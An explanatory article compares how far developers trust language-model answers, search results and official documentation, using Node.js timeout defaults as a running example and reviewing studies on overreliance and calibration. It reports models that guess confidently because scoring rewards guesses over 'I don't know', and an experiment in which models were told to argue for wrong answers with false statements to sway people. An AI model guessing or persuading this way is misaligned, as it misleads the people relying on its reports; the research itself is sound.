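# Developers' trust in language models compared with search engines and official documentation

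## Documentation, search results and model answers: how they differ

Software developers build programs largely from code that other people wrote, and to use that code they need many small facts, such as what a function accepts, what it does by default, and which release changed it. Official documentation, in which the maker of a piece of software describes how it behaves and what is supported in a given version, is meant to supply these facts. Search engines lead developers to the documentation and to other people's accounts of the same facts. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, developers have been able to ask a large language model instead, a program trained on enormous amounts of text that writes replies in ordinary prose.

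One concern is that developers trust a language model's answers more than the answers' accuracy warrants. A separate concern, easily confused with the first, is that they trust those answers more than they trust search results that are wrong just as often.

### Looking up a timeout

Node.js runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and many web servers run on it. Its `server.timeout` setting is the number of milliseconds a connection may sit inactive before the server closes it. Suppose a developer maintains a server on Node.js 18 and wants to know the default timeout. Some requests to this server take three or four minutes to process, so a short timeout would cut them off. With no timeout, a connection whose response never finishes could stay open until the client disconnects.

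Node's HTTP server has no timeout by default, since the default value, 0, switches it off. In version 12 the default was two minutes. Griggs's official release notes, *Node v13.0.0 (Current)*, list the removal of the default among several dozen "semver-major" changes, which are changes that can break existing programs. Anyone who answers without knowing the version is therefore guessing, even if the answer was correct for an earlier version.

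The documentation lists the setting and its default on a page that Node.js publishes, so a developer knows who owns the page. The developer can also tell which version it describes, because the project keeps separate copies for different releases and still hosts pages for very old ones. The version implies a date, since every release has one. In a newer layout, individual entries have a "History" heading, and a label marks any feature that developers should stop using.

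Search results give a less clear answer about the default value of Node.js's `server.timeout`. W3Schools' *Node.js server.timeout Property* gives the default as two minutes and, near the bottom of the page, lists the Node.js version as 0.9.12. GeeksforGeeks' *Node.js http.server.timeout Property*, last updated in April 2023, gives 0 for "the latest version" and two minutes for "the older version", without saying which version changed the default. Shigeoka's 2019 blog post, *Timeout Configuration Changes and Sample Code for Testing*, quotes two minutes from the documentation for version 12.13.0, which is correct for that version but doesn't help someone using version 18.

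A messy results page is still informative. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) point out in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* that a results page gives direct access to source material, lets people see whether sources agree, and offers hints about reliability through domain names and publishers. Someone who sees "two minutes" and "0" side by side has a reason to open the page on the project's own site. However, it takes time to click through several pages and put the pieces together.

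A developer who asks a model gets one composed answer. It might be the incorrect "the default is 120,000 milliseconds (two minutes)" or the correct figure, and the two replies would look much the same. The developer no longer sees the disagreement that was visible on the results page. Spatharioti and colleagues observe that the remaining clues are weaker too, since links to sources may be missing or in small footnotes, and the cited page may not match the reply. They were describing the tools of 2023, but the basic contrast between a list of sources and a single composed reply still holds.

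A mistake about a default can also take a long time to show. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a literature review, puts changed defaults in their own category because they alter what a program does without changing how developers call the function or causing a crash. In a similar case, version 18 of Node.js set `server.requestTimeout`, the time allowed for receiving a whole request, to five minutes. The developer kanongil (2023), tracing a fault in servers built with the hapi framework, found that the underlying code was also present in version 16, but that the effect appeared only from version 18, when the default changed from 0. Developers could run into the fault without changing their own programs.

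### How a model answers for a version it never saw

*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words. Training adjusts the model to assign high probability to text like its training data, and the model then replies to a question by continuing from it. No step in this process requires looking up the default value of a setting for a particular version. If most text about `server.timeout` gives two minutes, "two minutes" is a likely answer, whatever version the developer runs.

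Language models are trained on code and documentation from many library versions at once, which typically leads them to write code that is valid for one version but wrong for the version requested. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for a specified library version. For most of the models tested, accuracy fell on newer versions when the functions had changed and stayed nearly flat when they had not.

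A model's training data also stops at some date, which can be hard to determine. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, put 1,713 questions about news events to a range of models and looked for the point at which the answers suddenly got worse. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B that point was September 2023, against a declared cutoff of July 2024. When asked, the model gave its cutoff as September 2021, which matched neither date. The cutoff can also differ by subject. *Dated Data* (2024) found that a model's effective cutoff for a particular resource could be far from the reported one, partly because new snapshots of the web contain a lot of old pages. A model released long after version 13 of Node.js may still have been trained mostly on text about version 12.

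None of this explains why the model doesn't reply "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a two-part explanation. The first part concerns the initial training, and it holds even if the training text contains no errors. They compare producing a valid statement with the seemingly easier job of sorting statements into valid and invalid, and prove a lower bound:

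error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate at sorting) − (valid statements ÷ invalid ones) − δ

Here δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after this stage. For a fact with no pattern behind it, such as a stranger's birthday, sorting true dates from false ones is close to guessing, and there are hundreds of wrong dates for each right one, so the lower bound on the model's error rate is high. They also show that if 20% of birthdays occur exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

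A default value is largely arbitrary, since nobody could work out from first principles whether a timeout is 0 or 120,000. For an obscure library, the main problem is probably that few people have written about the default. Many have written about `server.timeout`, but much of what they wrote is out of date.

The second reason is what model developers reward afterwards. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, so a model tuned to score well will guess a specific answer rather than admit ignorance. Human raters can have the same effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, a preference that further training then builds into the model.

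The strength of this tendency varies widely between models. Pęzik and colleagues told every model to write "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. On questions dated after the last drop in performance, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95.1% and GPT-OSS-120B only 32.2%. These were 2025 models, and the questions were about news, where dates fairly obviously matter. A question about a default timeout doesn't signal that the answer may depend on the date, so a model that declines questions about recent news could still give an outdated answer here.

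### What retrieval changes

Many tools now use retrieval, so they no longer depend on the model's memory alone. The tool fetches documents that match the question, adds them to the model's input, and instructs the model to answer from them. If it fetches the Node.js page for version 18, the input contains the correct default, whether or not the model saw that version in training. The tool may also give the developer a link to the page.

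A tool with search access can still go wrong in several ways. It may not search at all, because, as Pęzik and colleagues note, models with search access may fail to recognise that a question is time-sensitive. If it does search, it has to find the right page, and it can come across the W3Schools tutorial just as a person can. It can also retrieve old material from inside a project. *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (2026) isolates that problem by keeping the type of source constant and varying only the age of the snapshot from which the tool retrieves code.

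Language models can give wrong answers even when they have the right documentation. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Asaduzzaman and Tian, 2026) tested 11 models on code that needed the new behaviour from 270 real updates to eight Python libraries. Without comprehensive documentation in the input, 42.55% of the generated examples ran. Structured documentation and larger models raised the rate to only 66.36%, and the models still used outdated patterns even when the input included the specification of the update. *NovelAPIBench* (2026) reports that models can do worse with successfully retrieved text than with the same knowledge supplied directly, which suggests that the surrounding material distracts them.

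A coding agent, a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps, could check the documentation whenever it was unsure, but like a person, it may not do so. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, examined 557 real sessions and found that reference pages for programming interfaces made up 1.3% of the agents' 3,033 interactions with documentation. Their method could not detect websites that an agent read through a browser, so the true share may be higher.

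### What makes documentation authoritative, and where it fails

A developer could skip all three sources and print the value of `server.timeout` from a running program. That would show what this copy of Node.js does today, but not what the maker intends to keep doing. Documentation has a standing here that no other source has, because when the software and its documentation disagree, the maker treats one of them as a bug and fixes it. The maker does not promise to keep behaviour that the documentation leaves out. Among the changes in version 13, for example, Griggs lists the removal of a method that had worked but that the project had never documented. A blog post or a model answer can describe the software's behaviour accurately without committing the maker to support it.

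Official documentation can be wrong or out of date. In February 2019 the Node.js project accepted a change by jbunton-atlassian (2019, *doc*) whose stated purpose was to correct the entry for another timeout function. The earlier research that Gao and Chen review found that developers update code comments less often than they should, that links in documentation stop working over time, and that people relied more on source code and colleagues than on documentation.

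And it can be hard to use. The current Node.js page on HTTP is extremely long, and a developer who searches it for "timeout" will find at least these four settings:

| Setting | What it limits | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `server.timeout` | Inactivity on a connection | 0 (no limit) |
| `server.requestTimeout` | Time to receive the whole request | 5 minutes |
| `server.headersTimeout` | Time to receive the request's headers | 60 seconds, or `requestTimeout` if shorter |
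| `server.keepAliveTimeout` | Idle time after a response, before the next request | 5 seconds |

The entries for `requestTimeout` and `headersTimeout` also both give 120 seconds as an example of a safe value, so a hurried reader can pick up the old, wrong number even from the correct page.

The developer wanted to know whether Node.js will cut off a request that takes four minutes to process. Developers can ask a model exactly that, and it can combine the four settings into a reply, whereas readers of the documentation have to combine them themselves. If the model is usually right and a mistake would be easy to fix, asking it first is sensible. So preferring models does not by itself show that developers trust them too much.

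### Trust, reliance and the question to answer

Trust is a person's belief that a source is right, and researchers usually measure it by asking. A developer who reads "there is no default timeout" and reports being 90% sure of it is expressing trust. Reliance is acting on the answer, and researchers measure it by watching what the person does, such as whether the developer deploys the server without changing the setting. A developer may call models unreliable in a survey but paste in a model's suggested timeout unchecked because they are in a hurry, or be nearly certain of an answer but check it anyway because the server handles payments.

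Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts answers and how often those answers are right. One answer about one timeout cannot show it. If the developer is 90% sure of each of a hundred such answers and about ninety are right, calibration is good; if sixty are right, the developer is overconfident. (The formulas come later, with the methods of measurement.)

Overreliance is acting on a wrong answer. For example, a model gives the default timeout as two minutes, and a developer on version 18 relies on Node.js to close stuck connections, which it never does. Underreliance is rejecting a correct answer, as when the model correctly answers that there is no default timeout and the developer rejects this because a tutorial gives two minutes. A single case of overreliance is not necessarily foolish, because anyone who uses a source that is right 95% of the time without checking every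 answer will sometimes act on a wrong one.

The central question is whether people accept more wrong answers from a model than from search results when the two are equally accurate. Without equal accuracy, the number of wrong answers accepted can be misleading. Suppose a model is wrong on 10 questions out of 100 and a search engine on 30. A developer who believes everything will act on 10 wrong answers from the model and 30 from the search engine, and the raw counts will wrongly suggest a special weakness for search. If both are wrong on 20, and developers act on 16 of the model's errors but only 10 of the search engine's, they are relying too much on the model compared with the search engine. Researchers also have to count the right answers that people reject, because a developer who believes nothing avoids overreliance but gets very little done.

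It is hard to compare search results and model answers at equal accuracy, because a results page has no single answer to mark right or wrong. The search for the timeout turned up two pages with the old default and one with both values. An experimenter could score the top link, the share of correct pages, or the conclusion a careful reader would reach, and these give different results. A difference in how many errors people catch would also be hard to interpret. If people catch more when they search, they may be more suspicious of search engines than of models, or they may be equally suspicious of both but see more on the results page that looks wrong.

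## Why a fluent answer may be believed too readily

A developer who asks for a default value usually doesn't know it, so they have to judge the answer by how it reads, where it came from and whether anything contradicts it. Psychologists have proposed several ways these clues could make a model's answers seem more reliable than they are. Most of the experiments used trivia or health questions, and the participants were students or members of the public, so applying the results to software documentation takes some guesswork.

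### Ease of reading and conversational form

Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily a person takes in a message. Simple words, large type and repetition all increase it, and people tend to believe a message more when they can process it easily. A developer who has seen the figure "two minutes" in several old tutorials will probably accept it from a model more readily than an unfamiliar one.

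A second explanation is that people believe a reply more because it comes in a conversation. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) examined both explanations in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*. They gave 1,222 people short texts on general knowledge. Some participants saw the text laid out as an encyclopedia article, some watched a recording of a chatbot typing the same words, and some heard a voice assistant read them. Half the texts contained errors, some of which a careful reader could catch without knowing the subject. One text, for example, advised people who meet a wolf to make loud noises so that the wolf won't notice them.

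Anderl and colleagues found that people who thought the texts were easier to follow also thought them more credible. But participants rated the chatbot and encyclopedia versions about equally easy (5.95 and 5.97 out of 7 in the first of two experiments), so ease of reading can't explain why they would believe one more than the other. The researchers also didn't deliberately vary ease of reading, so it's unclear whether it made the texts more credible. Official documentation is often much harder to read than a model's answer, so comparing those two might give a different result.

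The evidence for the effect of conversation is better, though uneven. In the second experiment, participants were worse at telling accurate from inaccurate texts when a chatbot typed them than when they read an encyclopedia page. In the first, the difference was not statistically significant. Participants did worse with the voice assistant than with the encyclopedia in both experiments. Removing the brand names did not change the results, so ChatGPT's reputation was probably not the cause. Anderl and colleagues suggest that a typed reply sets off habits from human conversation, where listeners normally assume the speaker is trying to be truthful.

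When the researchers asked about sources in general, the same participants rated online encyclopedias as the most trustworthy, which conflicted with their judgements of particular texts.

The effect may not be specific to AI. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, showed 405 people two true and two false health claims as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. On a five-point credibility scale, the false claims averaged 2.17 as an article, 2.56 as a ChatGPT conversation and 2.83 as a forum post. The true claims scored between 3.09 and 3.20 in all three formats. The formats also differed in other ways. The forum post had a username that hinted at medical expertise, and the article had a photograph.

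If the pattern holds for programming questions, people would catch fewer errors in a chat than in official documentation, but no fewer than in the forum threads that often appear in developers' search results.

### A single answer without an author

A model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) showed people several responses to one prompt, and some participants compared them and took agreement as a sign of accuracy. One participant said that disagreement among ten responses to an unusual question would lower their trust. Someone who receives only one response can't see whether the model's other responses would disagree with it.

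Ten responses from one model are a poor substitute for ten web pages, however. If a model was trained mostly on text about version 12 of Node.js, it could give the old two-minute default for `server.timeout` ten times in a row. The web pages gave different values because different people had written them at different times.

A single composed answer also hides who is responsible for each claim. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) tested how much people use this kind of information. Participants saw two responses to a question, one objectively better than the other, and judged which was more trustworthy. They then saw the same pair with an added explanation, such as the source of the information. Naming the source increased trust more than any other explanation, but only for factual or technical questions.

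Documentation questions are technical, so developers would probably use the name of a source if they had it. But this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that missing sources cause overtrust. If naming a source raises trust, leaving it out should lower trust. A missing source leads to overtrust only if people don't notice that it is missing, or if something else about the answer makes up for it.

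### Length and confident wording

A long, detailed explanation could lead people to trust an answer they know too little to judge. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The questions were hard enough that most participants had little knowledge to rely on. The researchers also had the probability that the model assigned to each answer, which participants never saw.

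Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own probabilities ranked the right answer higher between 75% and 78% of the time. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, and most of it was missing from the explanations.

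In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length and wording of the explanations. For one of the models, GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

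Participants did respond sensibly to expressions of doubt. "I am not sure" lowered their confidence, and when the researchers selected the responses whose wording matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates came closer to the truth. So people can use wording as a clue if the wording carries information. (Whether confidence markers work in practice is a separate matter.)

One reason an unsure model writes as if it were sure is that human raters prefer confident answers. Steyvers and colleagues also suggest that once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it. A model that has wrongly given two minutes as the default may go on to explain why two minutes is a sensible choice, which makes the number more convincing.

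The models in this study are now old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, so the amount of overconfidence is a poor guide to current tools. The effect of length is more likely to have lasted, because it concerns how people read.

### When checking is worth the time

Developers could avoid most of these problems by checking every answer, but this would take away much of the benefit of asking a model. A simple rule is to check when

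(chance of error) × (cost of error) > cost of checking.

Suppose a check takes 3 minutes and catches every error, and an error wastes 120 minutes if undetected but no further time if caught. A developer who believes the model is right 98% of the time expects to lose 0.02 × 120 = 2.4 minutes by skipping the check. This is less than 3, so the developer skips it. If the model is actually right only 90% of the time, skipping the check wastes 12 minutes on average, four times as long as the check takes.

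The developer in this example followed a sound rule for deciding when to check an answer, but used a wrong estimate of the model's accuracy, so the error was not carelessness. If the model really is right 98% of the time, skipping the check is sensible.

With these figures, checking is worthwhile only above an error rate of 2.5%, so a developer should check every answer if they believe the model is 97% reliable, but none if they believe it is 98% reliable. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) gives a fuller mathematical model, in which a worker can do a task alone, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. There too, a small change in the ability of the worker or the AI can switch the best choice from checking to not checking. The paper's model also allows for checks that miss errors. If the developer's 3-minute check catches only half of them, which is plausible when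 one page describes four different timeouts, checking is worthwhile only above an error rate of 5%.

People seem to check either nearly everything or nearly nothing. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. Participants could search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. For every question, 82 people opened a source other than an AI tool, while 63 never opened one. The researchers detected no difference in how often people checked right and wrong answers. People who generally trusted chatbots more checked less, but the researchers measured this trust after the task, so finding errors may have lowered it.

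That is roughly how people would behave if they applied one overall estimate of reliability to every answer. But money alone doesn't explain the checking. The bonus for a correct answer was £0.10, which participants earned in about half a minute at their normal rate of pay, so few checks were worth the time financially. The people who always checked presumably wanted to be right, or felt that the experiment called for it. Visiting ordinary websites did not predict higher accuracy. Yazan and colleagues had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so a quick search could easily seem to confirm them.

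How hard an answer is to check may affect how readily people accept it. In an experiment reported in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged AI answers using a document alone, passages retrieved from it, or an explanation written by a model. The passages and the explanation both made checking more efficient. But people accepted fewer answers with the passages and more with the explanation, including answers that were harder to check, perhaps because they wanted to avoid effort.

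Some people also say that they knowingly accept errors in return for convenience. *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025) surveyed 173 people about searching for information, excluding uses such as coding. Respondents rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that they would prefer ChatGPT to Google because it is easier to use, despite incorrect or misleading information. Daily users of both averaged 3.54, against 2.38 for people who used only Google daily. People who make this trade may still judge accurately how often ChatGPT is wrong.

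### Learning from a model's mistakes

If overtrust comes from a wrong estimate of reliability, experience should correct it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with just over a thousand people. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. Depending on the group, the adviser argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

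Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. The third randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. The fourth compared a language model with human advisers, who were other participants with no special expertise.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Switched after an always-right record | After a half-right record | After a never-right record |
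|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, model | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, model | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, model | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, model | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, model | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

The percentages are lower in the third experiment because people were harder to persuade on its final question. Each participant was asked the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, 67% of people still gave way to a model that had been right four times, and 21% to one that had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the model's track record made no statistically significant difference. The consistently right model persuaded 38% of people and the consistently wrong one 48%.

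Feedback protected people from a bad adviser, but it also seems to have left them more vulnerable to a good adviser's first mistake. Developers are closer to the second situation, because they would soon stop using a model that was always wrong.

People started believing the model before it had established a good track record. In the fourth experiment, 83% of those who disagreed with the model in the first conversation switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with a human adviser. Across the experiments, trust mostly started high and fell when feedback revealed errors.

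People sometimes followed a model even when they rated it as unreliable. In the first experiment, people gave the model that was never right 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of them adopted its answer in the final conversation. They felt very unsure about that question, so even bad advice may have seemed better than a guess.

Jones and colleagues told the models to argue for an assigned answer and allowed them to make false statements. A model that is mistaken about a timeout has no instruction to defend its answer and may back down when a developer objects. The participants also earned nothing for accuracy and weren't allowed to look anything up. The 48% is therefore not an estimate of how often developers would accept a wrong answer. It also can't show that models mislead people more than search results do, because the experiments didn't include a search engine. The effect of feedback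 is more useful, because people with and without it faced the same persuasive model.

### Which mistakes developers discover

Jones and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, feedback may come late, have several possible causes or never come. In programming, the feedback depends heavily on the question. If a model invents a function, the program typically fails when that line first runs, and the error message names the missing function. The developer loses a few minutes and learns something about the model.

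A wrong answer about a rate limit, the number of requests an online service accepts in a given period, can go unnoticed for months. The program works in testing, when one person is using it, and fails once enough customers arrive. By then the developer may blame the traffic and forget where the number came from. Deprecated functions, which the maker advises developers to stop using and may later remove, may also trigger a warning but often keep working until an upgrade.

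Developers get the least feedback when a model is wrong about an insecure default. Suppose a model says that a database requires a password by default, when in fact it accepts any connection. The program still behaves as the developer expects, so unless someone reviews the configuration, the first sign of the mistake may be a break-in. The mistake can also create far more work than the one in the earlier example. If it would create 40 hours of work, a 3-minute check is worthwhile even when the answer is 99.8% reliable.

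This uneven feedback can distort a developer's estimate of the model's reliability. Suppose a developer asks a model 100 questions. For 80 of them, a wrong answer would fail at once, and 2 answers do. For the other 20, a wrong answer would cause no visible problem, and 3 answers are wrong. The developer sees 2 failures in 100 and concludes that the model is 98% reliable, which by the earlier calculation is just enough to stop checking. But the model is right on only 85% of the 20 questions where errors aren't visible, and skipping a check on one of those loses the developer 18 minutes on average.

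Coding agents may strengthen this effect, because an agent can run the program and replace an invented function before the developer sees it. This makes the agent more useful, but it also hides errors that would have taught the developer to be careful.

### Reasons to expect less overtrust

Many people are wary of AI to begin with. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero review earlier research, including work on "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to rely on automated systems, particularly after seeing one make a mistake. They also cite an analysis of more than 190,000 participants, who rejected true information more often than they accepted false information. In their own experiment, the ChatGPT format did not significantly raise credibility overall.

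Such wariness can lead to underreliance. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who thought a question was too difficult for the chatbot were much more likely to reject its answer. This helped them when the chatbot was wrong but hurt them when it was right. A developer with the same habit would waste time by rejecting correct answers, and an average across many developers could hide both underreliance and overreliance.

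Fluency can also be a reasonable clue to truth, because familiar ideas are easier to take in and true ideas may be more common than false ones. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero found that the false health claims seemed newer to participants than the true ones, so judging by familiarity would have worked better than chance. Arguments are informative too. When Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments, people who were 90% confident in their original answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to switch if the model was arguing for the truth. For people who were 50% confident, the difference was about 1 point. Developers who ask about an unfamiliar library are probably closer to the second group.

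A weak argument may also be a better sign of a false answer when it comes from a person than when it comes from a model. In the fourth experiment, human advisers persuaded 65% of people when they argued for a true answer and 33% when they argued for a false one. The model persuaded 78% and 63%. The gap was smaller for the model, but the experiment was too small to establish that models differ from people in this respect.

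Familiarity is least helpful when a default has changed, because the old value is then the one that developers are most likely to recognise.

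## How overtrust is measured

Developers trust a source too much if they believe it more often than it is right. To show this, researchers have to measure both the developers' trust and the source's accuracy, but many studies measure only trust. Researchers measure trust by asking developers for ratings, asking how sure they are of each answer, or watching what they do with it. The same developers can appear trusting on one measure and wary on another.

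### Rating scales

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) used a typical rating scale. They showed 4,927 people answers to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. For each answer, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the score for "biased" so that a higher number always meant more trust, then averaged the five ratings.

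A scale like this is cheap, and it works for any source, including a page of documentation. Researchers usually check it with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people's responses to the different items rise and fall together. For k items with an average correlation of r, it is roughly

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Across the nine questions, alpha ranged from 0.87 to 0.91, which for five items means an average correlation between items of about 0.6. "Biased" fitted worst, with the underlying level of trust accounting for 17% to 32% of its variation, depending on the question, compared with at least 83% for "accurate". Someone can presumably find an answer about gun control accurate and still think it slanted. It's hard to say what would count as bias in an answer about a default timeout.

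A high Cronbach's alpha shows that the items measure much the same thing, which may have little to do with accuracy. Five of the nine questions in Li and Aral's study were policy debates, such as whether more gun control increases or reduces crime. These have no agreed answer, so nobody can say which ratings were too high. The finding that people rated AI search slightly below ordinary search is therefore evidence about relative trust, not overtrust.

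Even when the right answer is known, no rule converts points on a scale into probabilities. If a model is right 90% of the time, its answers might deserve a 5, a 6 or a 6.5. The average can also hide differences in opinion. A developer who doubts that an answer is accurate but finds it complete and unbiased might rate the five items 3, 5, 7, 6 and 4. Another who thinks the answer is right but leaves too much out might give 6, 6, 5, 2 and 6. Both average 5, but only the second developer is likely to use the answer.

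Ratings are also a weak guide to behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how much people said they relied on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

Behaviour can even change while ratings stay the same. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from a computer program. One group also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the program. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it. But when people had started with the wrong answer and the program was right, they switched to its answer 30% of the time without highlighting and 39% with it. (The difference was only just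 statistically significant.)

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and concluded that trust ratings don't necessarily reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately. For example, people may rate a system highly because it agrees with them. Ratings are still the natural way to find out what developers think of a tool, and their opinion may affect whether they adopt it.

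### Counting the errors that people accept

A more direct method is to show people some answers that are wrong and count how many they accept. The two basic formulas are

overreliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers shown

underreliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ right answers shown

In an invented example, developers answer 100 questions about software, some with a model and some with a search engine. Each tool is right on 80 of the questions. For simplicity, assume that every page of search results points to one answer, which developers can accept or reject just as they can the model's.

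| | Model users | Search users |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 15 | 8 |
| Overreliance rate | 75% | 40% |
| Underreliance rate | 5% | 10% |
| Final accuracy if developers look up every rejected answer correctly | 85% | 92% |

The model users finish with 15 errors and the search users with 8, although the tools are equally accurate. The search users do 20 lookups, compared with 9 for the model users. If a lookup takes 3 minutes, the search users spend 33 extra minutes to avoid 7 errors, which is worthwhile if an undetected error wastes more than about 5 minutes.

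Researchers often report a simpler number that doesn't show this difference. Eight of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used the agreement fraction, the share of the AI's answers that people accept. The search users made 16 mistakes, accepting 8 wrong answers and rejecting 8 right ones, but their agreement fraction still looks ideal because it is 80%, the same as the tool's accuracy.

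Another common measure is the share of answers that people handle correctly, by accepting right ones and rejecting wrong ones. Here it is 81% for the model users and 84% for the search users, a small difference even though one group accepted nearly twice as many wrong answers as the other. Because 80% of the answers were right, a developer who accepted all of them without reading them would score 80%.

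In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised this kind of score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people were no better at overriding wrong advice, which they did 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The explanations seem to have made people slightly more willing to accept advice, right or wrong, which raises the score whenever most of the advice is right.

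### Confidence in each answer

If researchers ask how likely an answer is to be right, from 0% to 100%, they can compare the reply directly with accuracy. The simplest comparison is

calibration gap = average confidence − share of answers that are right

Suppose the model users in the example are 90% confident on average and the search users are 78% confident. Both tools are right 80% of the time, so the model users are overconfident by 10 percentage points, while the search users are underconfident by 2 points and look almost perfectly calibrated.

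An average of −2 can hide large errors in opposite directions, however. Expected calibration error avoids this by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence and ignoring the sign of each group's gap:

expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose that developers were more confident in the answers they accepted than in those they rejected, as follows.

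| Answers | Number | Average confidence | Share right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, accepted | 91 | 93% | 83.5% | +9.5 |
| Model, rejected | 9 | 60% | 44% | +16 |
| Search, accepted | 80 | 82.5% | 90% | −7.5 |
| Search, rejected | 20 | 60% | 40% | +20 |

For the search users, the weighted gaps are −6 and +4 points. Their sum, the calibration gap, is −2, and the sum of their absolute values, the expected calibration error, is 10. The model users' expected calibration error is also about 10, so search users and model users are equally badly calibrated by this measure. Only the calibration gap shows that the model users lean towards overconfidence. The expected calibration error also depends on how researchers group the answers, and groups with few answers tend to inflate it.

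People can be well calibrated and still be unable to spot mistakes. A developer who knows that a tool is right 80% of the time, and therefore gives every answer 80% confidence, has a calibration gap and an expected calibration error of zero but cannot tell which answers are wrong. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also measured how often people rated a right answer above a wrong one.

Overconfidence in a model's answers may also have little to do with the model. Before their main experiments, Jones and colleagues tested their reasoning questions on 90 students who had no adviser. The students were 64.3% confident on average but right only 47% of the time, so they were overconfident in their own answers by about 17 points. The questions were meant to be hard, and most people would probably do better on documentation. Still, a gap of +10 for a model would be evidence of special trust in models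 only if the gap for search were smaller.

Confidence ratings also depend on which answer participants are asked to rate. Some researchers ask how confident participants are in the source's answer, and others ask about the participant's final answer. A developer who rejects the default timeout a model gives and finds the right one in the documentation may be 99% sure of the final answer but have little confidence in the model.

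### Asking for the person's own answer first

A developer may accept a wrong answer from a model because the model talked them out of a right one, or because they already believed the same wrong thing. The overreliance rate counts both. Schemmer and colleagues separate them by asking people for an answer, showing the AI's advice, and then letting them revise. They define two measures:

relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

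relative self-reliance = cases in which the person keeps a right answer despite wrong advice ÷ all cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Suppose the model users in the invented example had given their own answers first. They were wrong on 30 of the 80 questions that the model got right, and switched to its answer on 26 of those, so their relative AI reliance is 26 ÷ 30, or 87%. They were right on 8 of the 20 questions that the model got wrong, and kept their answer on 3 of those, so their relative self-reliance is 3 ÷ 8, or 38%. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one only 5 times. In the other 10 cases where they accepted the model's error, their first answer was also wrong.

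Studies need to measure both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, because a change that improves one can worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed the features behind a prediction, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

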